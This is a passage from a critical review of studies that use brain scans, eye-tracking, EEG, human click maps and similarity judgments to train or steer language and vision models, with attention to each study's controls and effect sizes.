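For GPT-2 on the *Moth* stories, gradient reversal significantly reduced brain prediction for only three of the six participants, so this was a weak test of the effects of removing brain-related information. The researchers emphasize losses in grammar and meaning, which several individual combinations show. But the difference averaged over all six combinations was not significant for any single area of language.

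The brain-tuned model beat the control in all six combinations, but the control's training included a reversed gradient from meaningless targets, which may have damaged it. The original model is a better reference point, and the brain-tuned model significantly beat it in four combinations. Unlike the original, though, the brain-tuned model had also practised predicting the words of the stories. Comparing it with a model tuned on mismatched scans without gradient reversal, which would have had the same practice, would show how much of the gain came from the scans.

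### Is brain-related information necessary?

In Merlin and Toneva's experiment, an already trained language model got worse at many language tests after they removed the features that predict the study's brain scans. They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

Language regions respond to what sentences mean and how words combine, so features that predict their activity are likely to be useful for language tasks. In the example with P and Q, gradient reversal deletes the information about whether a sentence mentions a person. The model will then do worse on any test that depends on this information, and it would do just as badly if the researchers had deleted the information without using a brain scan. The result may therefore show that models need information about meaning and grammar, which nobody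 disputes, rather than that they need to resemble a brain.

The control does not resolve this. As with other shuffled targets, the brain head can learn little relation between text and brain activity, so the reversed gradient removes little useful information from the model. The misaligned model and the control therefore differ both in whether the removed information was related to the brain and in how much information training removed.

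Merlin and Toneva's main safeguard is that the two models predicted words about equally well, which rules out the simplest explanation, that gradient reversal badly damaged one of them. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models were equal, and Merlin and Toneva measured word prediction only on held-out parts of the same stories. Word prediction can also stay the same while other abilities change. Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, trained four models to summarize books. All four then predicted brain activity better, but three of them did not get better at predicting words. Understanding can presumably also get worse without word prediction getting worse, so equal word prediction does not guarantee that the two models lost equal amounts of other useful information.

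A stronger control would remove a similar amount of information unrelated to the scans. Researchers could train the second head to predict another text model's activity on the same stories, and adjust its weight until the language model had lost as much of that information as the misaligned model lost about the brain. If the control did as badly on Holmes as the misaligned model, the damage would not be specific to brain-related information. Researchers could also subtract from the scans what word length, word frequency and parts of speech can explain, then remove from the language model only the information related to what remains.

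An even stronger claim is that brain-like features are strictly necessary, meaning that no model could handle language well without them. Removing these features from a model that had learned to rely on them cannot show this, because a model trained without them from the start might learn to solve the same tasks in another way.

Another experiment damaged the models first and then measured how well they predicted brain activity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), researchers set small groups of parameters to zero in six multilingual models, then used the models to predict fMRI from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who listened to about 100 minutes of stories. Zeroing parameters that mattered across languages reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60 percent. Zeroing those that mattered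 mainly for one language weakened predictions mostly for its native speakers. This is good evidence that features useful for language also help to predict brain activity. Together with Merlin and Toneva's result, it suggests that the features useful for language and those that predict brain activity overlap heavily, but such an overlap would produce both findings even if resembling the brain had no benefit of its own.

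### Steering answers to logic problems

The language regions are largely separate from the areas that people use to reason. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026), from Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, used public fMRI recordings of the reasoning areas in ten adults as they solved 70 short logic problems. In one problem, all blons are pink, all pink things are young and Ken is a blon, and participants had to judge whether Ken is pink. The participants got 86.4 percent right, while ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters scored between 71.4 and 97.1 percent.

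Linear maps from the models' activity predicted activity in the reasoning regions at about 76 percent of the noise ceiling. The problems were of two types, one about categories and one about orderings such as who is slower than whom, and brains and models each represent the two types differently. Within each type, the score fell to about 27 percent, so much of the higher score came from telling the two types apart.

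The team used the scans in two ways, and only one of them involved training. The first, steering, leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activity while it works on a problem. For each person and layer, the researchers fitted a linear map Wx + b from the model's activity x to that person's voxels. When the model got a problem wrong that the person had got right, they changed x to bring Wx closer to the recorded activity y. In the version based on squared error, the direction of the change is

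Wᵀ(y − Wx)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose there are two activities, x = (1, 0), one voxel with y = 3, and W = (1, 2). Then Wx is 1, the error is 2, and the direction is (2, 4). A tenth of that step changes x to (1.2, 0.4), and Wx rises to 2. The researchers left out the constant b because steering worked better without it. As a result, the model's predicted activity moves towards y + b rather than towards the activity they had recorded.

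In six models, this steering corrected every wrong answer, but the result is not comparable to a 100 percent test score because each problem had only two possible answers and the researchers knew which was right. They checked the answer every five steps, stopped as soon as it became correct, and counted a success if any of the ten people's scans worked. With one person's scans, the success rate was between 52 and 86 percent. When they steered answers that were already right, between 1.6 and 37.6 percent became wrong, depending on how far they let the activity move.

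When the researchers allowed only small changes, steering with random numbers succeeded much less often than steering with scans, so the scans helped find useful directions. For a fairer test of practical value, the researchers averaged the successful directions and added the result to the model's activity on new problems. This improved four of the six models but not the other two. It also improved a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

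### Training on 70 scanned problems

The second method does train the models, using low-rank adaptation to adjust their middle layers. The researchers trained all ten models on both the correct answers to the 70 problems and similarity to the scans at the same time. They used the scans only for problems that the model had got wrong and the person had got right. They trained the comparison models on the answers alone.

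Adding the scans raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on new problems with the premises in every possible order. Individual models gained 0.5 to 6.4 points. The average is a better guide to what the method adds than the gain of up to 13 points highlighted in the abstract, which comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on a type of logic problem that was not in the training set. The larger figure also compares the best of five runs with scans (83.7 percent) with the best of five without (70.5 percent).

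Part of the gain did not depend on brain data. Replacing the scans with random numbers also improved on training with answers alone, though by less than real scans did. Replacing them with a code for the correct answer did no better than random numbers. A stricter control would shuffle each person's real scans so that they were paired with the wrong problems of the same type.

The scans might also contain the answers through activity related to pressing buttons rather than reasoning. Participants answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the regions used include the precentral gyrus, which includes cortex that controls finger movements. Xiao and colleagues chose voxels that were more active while people judged a conclusion than while they read the premises, which could favour voxels involved in pressing a button. If each button always meant the same answer, the activity from a correct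 response would indicate the right answer. The failure of the answer code counts against this explanation, but a simple code may be harder to learn from than a pattern spread over many voxels. Leaving out the motor areas would test the explanation more directly.

The researchers also made several choices that favoured the brain-guided models. For three models, they dropped three people whose scans had steered the training poorly. For two, they switched to another similarity measure because it gave slightly better results, and for one, they started from a model that had already been trained on scans. They did not run a comparable search for good settings for the models trained on answers alone.

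The training also did not consistently make the models better at predicting brain activity. It increased the similarity it optimized, but the ordinary encoding score rose in some models and fell in others. So even if the gain in accuracy is entirely real, it does not show that models reason better when they become more brain-like in the usual sense.

A second dataset gives the method some independent support. It contains brain scans of people comparing pairs of shapes and textures. The pictures were described to the models in words, and steering based on the scans corrected about 80 percent of the models' wrong answers. In five models, training on both scans and answers again worked better than training on answers alone.

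If the only goal is better logic, generated problems are much easier to produce as training data than scans, because a program can write them along with their answers. In a test on Mistral-7B with one random seed, scans still helped after the team added up to 192 such problems, but a program could supply thousands. Another language model could also serve as the teacher. Llama-3.3-70B solved 97.1 percent of the original problems, over ten percentage points more than the people who were scanned, and its activity on them can be recorded without noise.

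## Eye movements and reading EEG as extra signals for language models

Recording where readers look is much cheaper than recording their brain activity. An eye tracker films the eyes while a person reads at their own pace, and an ordinary webcam can do the same less precisely. Researchers have used such recordings, sometimes with EEG, to train language models or as an extra input to them.

### What gaze records

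When people read, their eyes rest on a word for around 200 to 250 milliseconds (a fixation), then jump to another. They skip many short, predictable words and sometimes jump back to an earlier word (a regression).

Someone reading "The committee postponed the vote" might look at "committee" for 240 milliseconds and "postponed" for 210, go back to "committee" for 180, return to "postponed" for 150 and then move on to "vote". For "postponed", the first fixation duration is 210 milliseconds and the total reading time is 360. The go-past time is 540, because it runs from first landing on a word to moving beyond it and includes regressions to earlier words. The reader skipped both instances of "the".

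These times track effort because readers look longer at words that are long, rare, unfamiliar or hard to predict from context. But a long fixation shows that the reader is doing more processing, not which kind, as Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals*. They hoped EEG would supply the missing information.

### Gaze and EEG from the same readers

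Their data came from the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo), which records eye movements and EEG at the same time. According to *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021), it covers 30 native English speakers who each read for three to six hours. Twelve read 1,107 sentences and the other 18 read 739. *ZuCo 2.0* (2019) explains that the readers saw whole sentences, rather than single words at a fixed pace, and that the eye tracker shows which stretch of EEG belongs to which word.

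Hollenstein and colleagues averaged the signals over the 12 readers of the first part and fed them into small networks alongside the text. The tasks were finding names, classifying relations such as employer or birthplace, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, with or without a neutral option. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a network's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

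| Task | Text only | With gaze | With EEG | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 82.9 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Relations | 57.7 | 62.0 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 82.5 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Sentiment, three classes | 57.2 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

Both signals helped on every task, but combining them never beat the better of the two. The networks also received recordings from people who had read the test sentences. If readers react differently to hostile and friendly reviews, their recordings may contain part of the answer, so these gains don't show that the networks got better at processing text.

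The researchers built a lexicon of average gaze and EEG values for each word, so that the model would not need a reader at test time. On larger collections of text, gaze values from the lexicon raised the score by 0.4 points for names, 0.9 for relations and 0.4 for three-class sentiment, and lowered it by 0.4 for two-class sentiment. EEG values raised the score only for names and lowered it by up to 2.9 points for sentiment. A lexicon gives "bank" the same value in every sentence, so it loses the effect of context and keeps mostly fixed properties of the word, such as its length and frequency.

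### Gaze as an extra prediction task

A network can also learn to predict gaze while it learns its main task, much as in co-training with brain recordings. Once trained, it needs no recordings. When Hollenstein and colleagues tried this on finding names, accuracy was 87.34 percent both with and without gaze prediction, and 87.31 percent with EEG prediction. Accuracy rose to 91.29 percent when the network instead predicted how common each word is, which requires only a word count, and to 91.87 percent when it predicted both word frequency and gaze. On sentiment, no combination improved accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

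Names are often rare words, which may be why word frequency helped so much there. Readers also look at rare words for longer, so any study that claims a benefit from gaze data should compare it with the benefit from word frequency.

### A control with random numbers

The 2019 experiments had no control with a meaningless signal. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) added one by replacing the EEG with random numbers. It also compared word representations learned from scratch with those from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large text collection, and with those from BERT. The F1 scores for two-class sentiment show why both comparisons matter. Where there are two scores, the first is for a recurrent network that processed the added signal and the second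 is for a convolutional one.

| Word representations | Text only | Random numbers | Gaze | Full EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 55.2 | 54.1 / 52.8 | 58.6 / 61.0 | 52.5 / 57.2 |
| GloVe | 72.8 | 70.9 / 76.2 | 78.1 / 78.3 | 72.5 / 77.2 |
| BERT | 89.3 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 90.4 / 88.1 | 90.6 / 92.6 |

With BERT and the recurrent network, random numbers worked better than gaze or the full EEG signal. With the convolutional network, EEG was 4.3 points better than random numbers. The task had only 263 sentences, so two points is about five sentences.

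The researchers also split the EEG into frequency bands, and the best band often beat the full signal. This gave EEG six chances to produce a high score, while random numbers had one. The significance tests corrected for the number of EEG versions but compared EEG only with text alone, not with random numbers. The strongest EEG result was on classifying relations with BERT, where the best band scored 70.7, compared with 62.3 for text alone and 51.1 for random numbers. Assigning real EEG to the wrong words as a control would show whether this improvement depends on what people were reading.

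### Guiding a model's attention

Many language networks compute an attention weight for each word, which determines how much that word contributes to the result. Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence classification with human attention*, trained these weights to follow gaze. Their recurrent network gives each word i an activity list h_i and a score a_i, and represents the sentence as the sum of the lists, each multiplied by a_i / Σa. The loss is

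L = L_label + λ Σ (a_i − g_i)²

where L_label is the error on the main task and g_i is how long people's fixations on the word lasted on average, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the values of g for "The film was dull" are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8, and the network gives every word a score of 0.5. The gaze term is then 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.42, and training shifts attention away from "the" and "was" and towards "dull".

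Training alternates between the labelled sentences and the gaze recordings, so the two can come from different texts. The gaze data came from 10 people reading about 2,400 newspaper sentences and 12 people reading 700 sentences from the ZuCo corpus. The main tasks were detecting sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language, mostly in tweets and learners' essays.

Fixation times raised the average F1 over seven tests from 60.92 to 62.67. When Barrett and colleagues replaced them with word rarity and searched just as thoroughly for good settings, the score was 61.88, so rarity alone produced more than half of the gain. The remaining 0.8 points were statistically significant but could reflect word length or predictability, which the control did not include.

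They did not try shuffled fixation times either. The ordinary network attended to only one or two stretches of each sentence, while the gaze-trained one spread its attention more widely. Training on a meaningless target, such as shuffled times, might also spread attention and bring some of the same benefit.

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, used predicted gaze instead. They trained a network on fixation times simulated by E-Z Reader, a psychological model of eye movements, then refined it on a small amount of human data. They multiplied each word's attention score by the network's prediction u for that word, before a softmax function turned the scores into weights that sum to one.

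If two words both score 2, they normally get 50 percent of the attention each. Multiplying the scores by u values of 0.2 and 0.8 changes them to 0.4 and 1.6, and the weights become 23 and 77 percent. If both scores were −2, multiplying by u would favour the word that people look at less, so the main network has to learn scores that make good use of u. The gaze network keeps learning during training on the main task, so its final output may not match where people look.

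Sood and colleagues report beating the previous best system for paraphrasing questions by more than 10 points on BLEU-4, which measures the overlap with a reference text in sequences of up to four words. Their own comparisons show that gaze accounts for little of this:

| Version | Paraphrasing (BLEU-4) | Shortening sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best system | 17.9 | 85.1 |
| No gaze network | 27.81 | 83.4 |
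| Gaze network with random starting weights | 27.11 | 83.7 |
| Gaze network trained on gaze, then frozen | 28.26 | 83.9 |
| Gaze network trained on gaze, then adapted | 28.82 | 85.0 |

The version with random starting weights is a good control because it has as many parameters as the full system. Compared with it, training on gaze added 1.7 points on paraphrasing and 1.3 on shortening sentences. This is better evidence than most gaze studies offer, though the study lacks a comparison with word frequency.

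Even a perfect match in attention would not make a network's representations human-like. Fixation data gives only a few numbers per word, and readers may spend equally long on "trophy" and "tumour", so a network could reproduce every fixation time and still treat the two words as near synonyms. Gaze can be a useful hint about which words are difficult or relevant, but it is little help in finding out which meanings people treat as similar. EEG provides many more numbers per word, but the ZuCo experiments measured task performance, not whether the networks became more brain-like.

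### Predicted gaze in reward models

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between them. If it scores the preferred answer r₁ and the other r₂, the predicted probability of that preference is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A one-point lead gives a probability of 73 percent. Training the reward model raises this probability for the choices people made, and its scores can then guide the chatbot's training.

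Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added gaze information to reward models without recording anyone reading the answers. Two existing networks predicted gaze measures, such as total reading time, from the text alone. A small trainable network converted the predictions into the format of the reward model's word representations. The researchers then either added the converted predictions to those representations or placed them in front of the text. The reward models started from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

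On one set of human preferences, the best gaze version of each model raised accuracy from about 66 percent to 70–72 percent. On another, accuracy rose from 53–55 percent to 59–62 percent. The largest gain was 9.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 17 percent increase relative to the original accuracy. The second test set has only 364 pairs of answers, so each accuracy score on it has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

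The paper also highlights a relative gain of more than 40 percent for Mistral on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The original model scored 41.2 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the best gaze version scored 60.5 percent. The size of the gain reflects the original model's poor score more than the value of gaze data.

These gains are larger than those of Barrett and colleagues and Sood and colleagues, but the controls are weaker. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared each model only with the same model without gaze features. They did not try random or shuffled features, word frequency, or an untrained gaze predictor. The extra inputs and trainable parameters might have helped by themselves.

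It is also unclear what predicted gaze could add. As with model neurons, the prediction is computed from the stimulus, so it contains no information about how anyone reacted to that answer. At most, it transfers general reading habits, such as lingering on rare words, from the people in the original recordings. Those recordings covered a few thousand sentences, none written by a chatbot. The researchers name this as a limitation and suggest recording people as they read chatbot answers. They also leave open whether a more accurate reward model of this kind would produce a better chatbot.

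*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines gaze-based reward models with findings on how people recognize letters. *EyeMulator* (2025) used the gaze of 27 programmers to mark which parts of a program deserve attention, then fine-tuned code models with these marks. It reports that the marks changed the models' behaviour in ways that depended on the task, but this does not show a benefit specific to human gaze.

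### Do the gains survive in large models?

A language model gives each word a probability p based on the preceding text. The word's surprisal, −log₂ p, is 1 bit if p is one half and 10 bits if p is 1/1,024. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, so a model that predicts text well already has much of the information needed to predict reading times. *GazBy* (2022) reports that researchers have also trained BERT to predict gaze in several languages.

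This suggests that gaze should help less as models improve, and the sentiment scores from 2021 fit that expectation. Gaze added 3 to 6 points to representations learned from scratch and about 5 to GloVe. With BERT, it raised the score by 1 point in one network and lowered it by 1 in the other. The gain also shrank with BERT on three-class sentiment. The pattern did not hold on relations, where gaze lowered the scores of the two simpler representations and raised BERT's in one of the two networks.

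The results with Llama and Mistral seem to suggest the opposite, since both models are far larger than BERT. A large model may contain the information in predicted gaze but use it better when given it as a separate input. But without a control for the extra input, these results cannot show that gaze itself remains useful for models this large.

Recorded reactions may help predict which of two good answers a particular person liked, which even a perfect model of text cannot determine. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's mouse movements and used webcams to record where they looked as they read answers from current chatbots. The final data came from 59 online workers. Reward models that saw only the text predicted the workers' choices between two answers with about 55 percent accuracy, regardless of model size, and Claude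 Sonnet 4.6 was close to chance. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, reached 64 percent when it also used gaze and mouse data.

Mouse data mattered more than eye-tracking data, except with short answers that people could read without scrolling. This should keep costs down, since any website can record mouse activity. When Chang and colleagues trained eight language models on preferences predicted this way, answer quality improved by an average of 0.35 on their scale, compared with 0.12 for preferences predicted from text.

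The 64 percent may be too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the random forest. Some features may have ranked among the 50 because they happened to fit those comparisons. Choosing the features again within each training portion would remove this advantage.

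## Matching where networks look to where people look

Eye movements show where people look, but not which parts of a picture they need in order to recognize what is in it. Thomas Serre's group at Brown University had people mark those parts in photographs. The group then trained image classifiers to base their decisions on the same parts and tested whether this also made the classifiers better models of the monkey brain and harder to attack.

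### What a gradient map shows

A feature importance map gives each pixel in an image a number for how much it matters to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label such as "cow" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Pixels with larger effects get higher numbers. The gradient can be computed with backpropagation, the same method used to train the network.

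Suppose a network's score for "cow" is 2a + 5b, where a is the brightness of the snout and b is the brightness of the grass. The gradient is 2 for the snout and 5 for the grass, so the gradient map shows that the network relies mostly on the background.

Gradient maps can mislead because they show only the effects of small changes. Suppose instead that the score is 1 − max(0, 1 − 4s), where s measures how clearly the snout is visible. The score rises from 0 when there is no snout to 1 at s = 0.25, then stays at 1. In a clear photograph with s = 0.6, a small change to the snout has no effect, so the gradient there is zero even though the score depends entirely on the snout. Real gradient maps also look speckled, so researchers often average them over several slightly altered copies of a picture.

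### The ClickMe game

The human maps came from an online game, ClickMe, which Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and painted over the most informative parts with the mouse. The player's partner, an image classifier, received only the painted parts. The round ended when the classifier's top five guesses included the right category, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points for faster recognition. The classifier succeeded in about half of the rounds.

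In total, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. For animals they mostly painted the face, and for vehicles the front, the wheels or the cockpit. Two players' maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.58 on average. Maps of two different photographs still correlated at 0.18, probably because objects tend to be near the centre.

The 200 most frequent players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.6 percent in both), which suggests that they had not learned to pick out what helps the network rather than what helps people. On ten pictures that the researchers had also used in an earlier game between two people, the maps from the two games correlated at 0.59.

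In another experiment, 120 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. Those who saw only the parts marked by ClickMe players reached their best accuracy with 6 percent of the pixels visible, while those who saw the parts that attract attention during free viewing needed the whole picture.

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues first used the maps to train a network's attention, much as Barrett and colleagues did with gaze. On the full ImageNet task, with maps for about 16 percent of the training images, accuracy rose from 72.7 to 73.8 percent. Replacing each map with a rectangle around the painted area gave 72.8 percent, so the gain depended on which parts people had chosen, not just on the object's rough location.

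### The neural harmonizer

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) applied the maps to the gradient instead, which works for any network that backpropagation can train. Their method, the neural harmonizer, which they present in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, uses the loss

L = L_class + λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, g is the network's gradient map for the photograph, and φ is the human map. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes. z rescales a map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't matter. The ⁺ sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to the most important areas. The last term penalizes large weights θ. Because the loss contains a gradient, training requires extra computation to find how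 each weight affects that gradient.

Comparing the maps at several sizes helps because people paint imprecisely. Suppose the human map of a four-pixel strip is (0, 4, 0, 0). One network's map is (4, 0, 0, 0), a near miss, and another's is (0, 0, 0, 4), on the background. At full size, both differ from the human map by 2.45. After neighbouring pairs are averaged, the human map and the near miss are both (2, 0), so they differ by 0, while the background map is (0, 2) and differs from the human map by 1.41. Only the coarser comparison scores the near miss as closer to the human map than the background map is.

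Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks: VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT divides a picture into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. They trained the networks on all of ImageNet and dropped the map term for photographs without a human map. They scored each network by the correlation between its gradient maps and the human maps, as a percentage of the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players (0.66).

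The ViT's match to the human maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent. Fel and colleagues report that its accuracy also improved by 4 percent, while a later paper from the group gives accuracies of 73.2 percent before the training and 75.7 percent after. The 2022 paper reports similar improvements for VGG16 and ResNet50, but only a minimal gain in accuracy for EfficientNetB0. The researchers did not train networks on maps from the wrong photographs as a control, so some of the accuracy gain could come from the extra constraint rather than from where people clicked. The ViT had the most to gain from any constraint, since transformers have few built-in assumptions about images and usually need far more training data than ImageNet provides.

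### Accuracy and human-like maps part ways

Fel and colleagues developed the harmonizer in response to a survey in the same paper, which compared 84 existing networks with the ClickMe maps. The match improved with accuracy up to a point, then tended to worsen. The best match was 38 percent, for DenseNet121. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8 percent, matched at 22 percent, no better than a network with 63 percent accuracy. Only 42 of the 84 did better than a single map, the average of all the human maps, used for every picture. The harmonized networks had both higher accuracy and a better match than their ordinary versions.

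Fine-grained noise in their gradients is not the whole reason newer networks score badly, because the trade-off remained when the researchers shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, which averages out such noise. Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that often appear with certain labels.

They also had 199 people judge whether pictures showed an animal when between 1 and 100 percent of the pixels marked as important were visible, and gave the networks the same task. More accurate networks again resembled people less in how quickly their performance improved as more pixels appeared. The harmonized ViT resembled people closely, although it had not been trained on this task. This is better evidence of human-like recognition than the map scores, which measure what the harmonizer was trained to improve.

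### From human clicks to monkey neurons

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested whether the trade-off also applies to the brain. On three public sets of IT recordings, the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting the neurons' responses, so the earlier finding that better classifiers make better brain models no longer held.

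The team then used recordings from two macaques that kept their gaze still while each image appeared at many positions. This moved different parts of the image into the area the neurons respond to and produced a map of which parts excited them. The data covered 95 neurons but only 28 images, 14 per animal. Among 135 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy again tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. On average, six harmonized networks predicted the responses significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks.

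Here, training only on human behaviour, in the form of clicks, improved the networks' match to neurons in another species looking at different pictures. Dapello and colleagues had done the reverse, training directly on IT recordings and finding more human-like errors. The improvement here could not have come from learning the quirks of a recording, because the networks were never trained on one.

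How far the improvement extends is less clear. The team also tested seven networks on a standard set of IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark for models of the visual brain:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary → harmonized | IT prediction score, ordinary → harmonized |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 67.2% → 67.4% | 0.523 → 0.524 |
| ResNet50 | 76.0% → 77.2% | 0.501 → 0.502 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 75.4% → 77.5% | 0.506 → 0.508 |
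| ViT | 73.2% → 75.7% | 0.493 → 0.499 |
| ConvNext | 74.3% → 75.8% | 0.519 → 0.524 |
| MaxViT | 78.6% → 78.7% | 0.541 → 0.543 |
| LeViT | 74.9% → 75.4% | 0.472 → 0.473 |

All seven scores rose, but the gains are tiny. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise less than 1 percent of the time. The gains may be so small partly because the pictures in the standard set look much less like ImageNet photographs than the 28 in the main experiment do.

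The choice of neurons could also explain why harmonizing helped so much. The main experiment recorded from patches of IT that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players mostly painted faces when the picture showed an animal. Harmonizing teaches a network to favour faces over backgrounds, which is much of what it needs to predict where in a picture these neurons respond. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the neurons also responded to other objects, and that the trade-off with accuracy appears in the standard recordings too. That supports the trade-off, but the evidence for a large benefit from harmonizing still comes from the face patches. Training on plain outlines of the objects would show whether a network needs people's choice of parts or only has to ignore the background.

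The team estimates that the harmonized networks explain 50 to 60 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity. Because the animals did not see the same image repeatedly at the same position, the team based the noise ceiling on how well one neuron's responses correlated with another's. This is an unusual substitute, so the percentage is uncertain.

### Attacks on harmonized networks

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks, including 14 harmonized ones. They measured the smallest image change that altered each network's answer, and how well its location matched the ClickMe maps. They argue that an attack on a monkey's face is less dangerous than one on the leaves behind it, because people are more likely to notice a change to the face or be misled by it themselves.

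Fooling more accurate networks took larger changes to an image (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those changes fell less on the parts that people find important (−0.53). The most accurate network, from the EVA family, was about as hard to attack as adversarially trained networks, but successful attacks on it mostly altered the background.

A harmonized ResNet50 withstood changes averaging 14.69 in size, about 61 percent of the 23.95 that an adversarially trained ResNet50 withstood. Harmonizing avoided the usual loss of accuracy, whereas the adversarially trained network was much less accurate on ordinary images. Attacks on harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network.

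The better match in location follows almost directly from the training, because the attack changes pixels along the gradient and the harmonizer had trained the gradient to be large where people clicked. The larger size of the changes is more informative, but the attack took only three steps at each strength. As with the single-step attacks on V1-trained networks, a longer search might find smaller harmful changes. A slower, stronger attack on 100 networks gave a similar ranking, which supports the general trend more than the exact figures for harmonized networks. The researchers also did not show the attacked pictures to people, so the claim that people would notice the changes or make the same mistakes is untested.

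### The same place for different reasons

ClickMe players already knew the category, so they did not have to recognize anything. Their maps record what they thought would help someone else, which may differ from what their own visual system uses. The half-second experiment shows that the marked parts are enough for recognition, but not that people normally rely on them.

Even a perfect match in location would not show which features a network uses there. Two networks might both depend on a dog's head, one because of the shape of the ears and the other because of the texture of the fur. Their importance maps might look the same, but the networks would respond differently to a picture of a dog with a cat's fur.

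The result also depends on the kind of map. Fel and colleagues computed a second map for the ViT from its attention weights, and these maps correlated with the human ones about equally well for the harmonized network (0.38) and the ordinary one (0.39). They conclude that harmonizing changes how the network turns information into a decision, not how it distributes attention. That is plausible given the animal test, but it means that "looking where people look" describes only the network's gradient.

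### Newer vision models

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the survey to hundreds of networks. Of these, 111 recognized objects about as well as people and four did better. Among the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, the match to IT on the standard recordings rose until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

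The match to ClickMe maps also rose and then fell. This time an adversarially trained network matched best, not DenseNet121. The 2025 survey included more networks and used smoothed gradients, so part of the ranking may depend on how researchers compute the maps.

The harmonized networks in these studies learned from ImageNet alone, because ClickMe covers only ImageNet pictures. Fel and colleagues expected that a model like CLIP, which learned from far more images, might need many more human maps. Linsley, Feng and colleagues suggest having a network predict the missing maps. As with model neurons, this would raise the question of whose biases the student learns. Training a network to match human maps more closely can also lower its accuracy. When they increased λ₁ for MaxViT from 1 to 10, its match rose from 45.3 to 59.0 percent and its accuracy fell from 78.6 to 78.1 percent.

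Training on human maps may not be the only way to improve the match. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, including Serre (2026), trained networks without click data, both to name the object and to estimate how probable the image itself is. They varied the balance between these two goals in 11 steps while keeping the architecture and training images the same, which the surveys of existing networks could not do. The match to ClickMe maps was best at an intermediate balance, as were the scores on five other comparisons with people.

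The best mixture was never at either end, but this alone is weak evidence that the mixture matters. If it made no difference, the best of 11 mixtures would fall between the ends 9 times out of 11, and would do so in all six comparisons about 30 percent of the time. However, the best mixtures were often near the middle, which is harder to explain by chance. Adding the harmonizer's loss when training these networks would show whether human clicks still contribute anything once the training goals are well balanced. A better match may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines whether networks with a better match also tend to have features that people can interpret.

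## Training on human similarity judgments instead of recordings

Researchers can also ask people which things are alike, then train a network until it treats the same things as alike. Collecting these judgments requires only a web browser and a small payment. Training on them targets representational alignment more directly than training on gaze or on clicks like those in ClickMe, where people mark parts of a picture.

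In the most common version of the task, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. The largest collection, THINGS, has 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people. It covers 1,854 kinds of object, with one photograph of each.

### From a choice to a loss

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, turn a network's representation into a prediction of the choice. For every pair in the triplet they compute a similarity S, such as the dot product of the two lists of activities. The predicted probability that people find images a and b the most similar pair is

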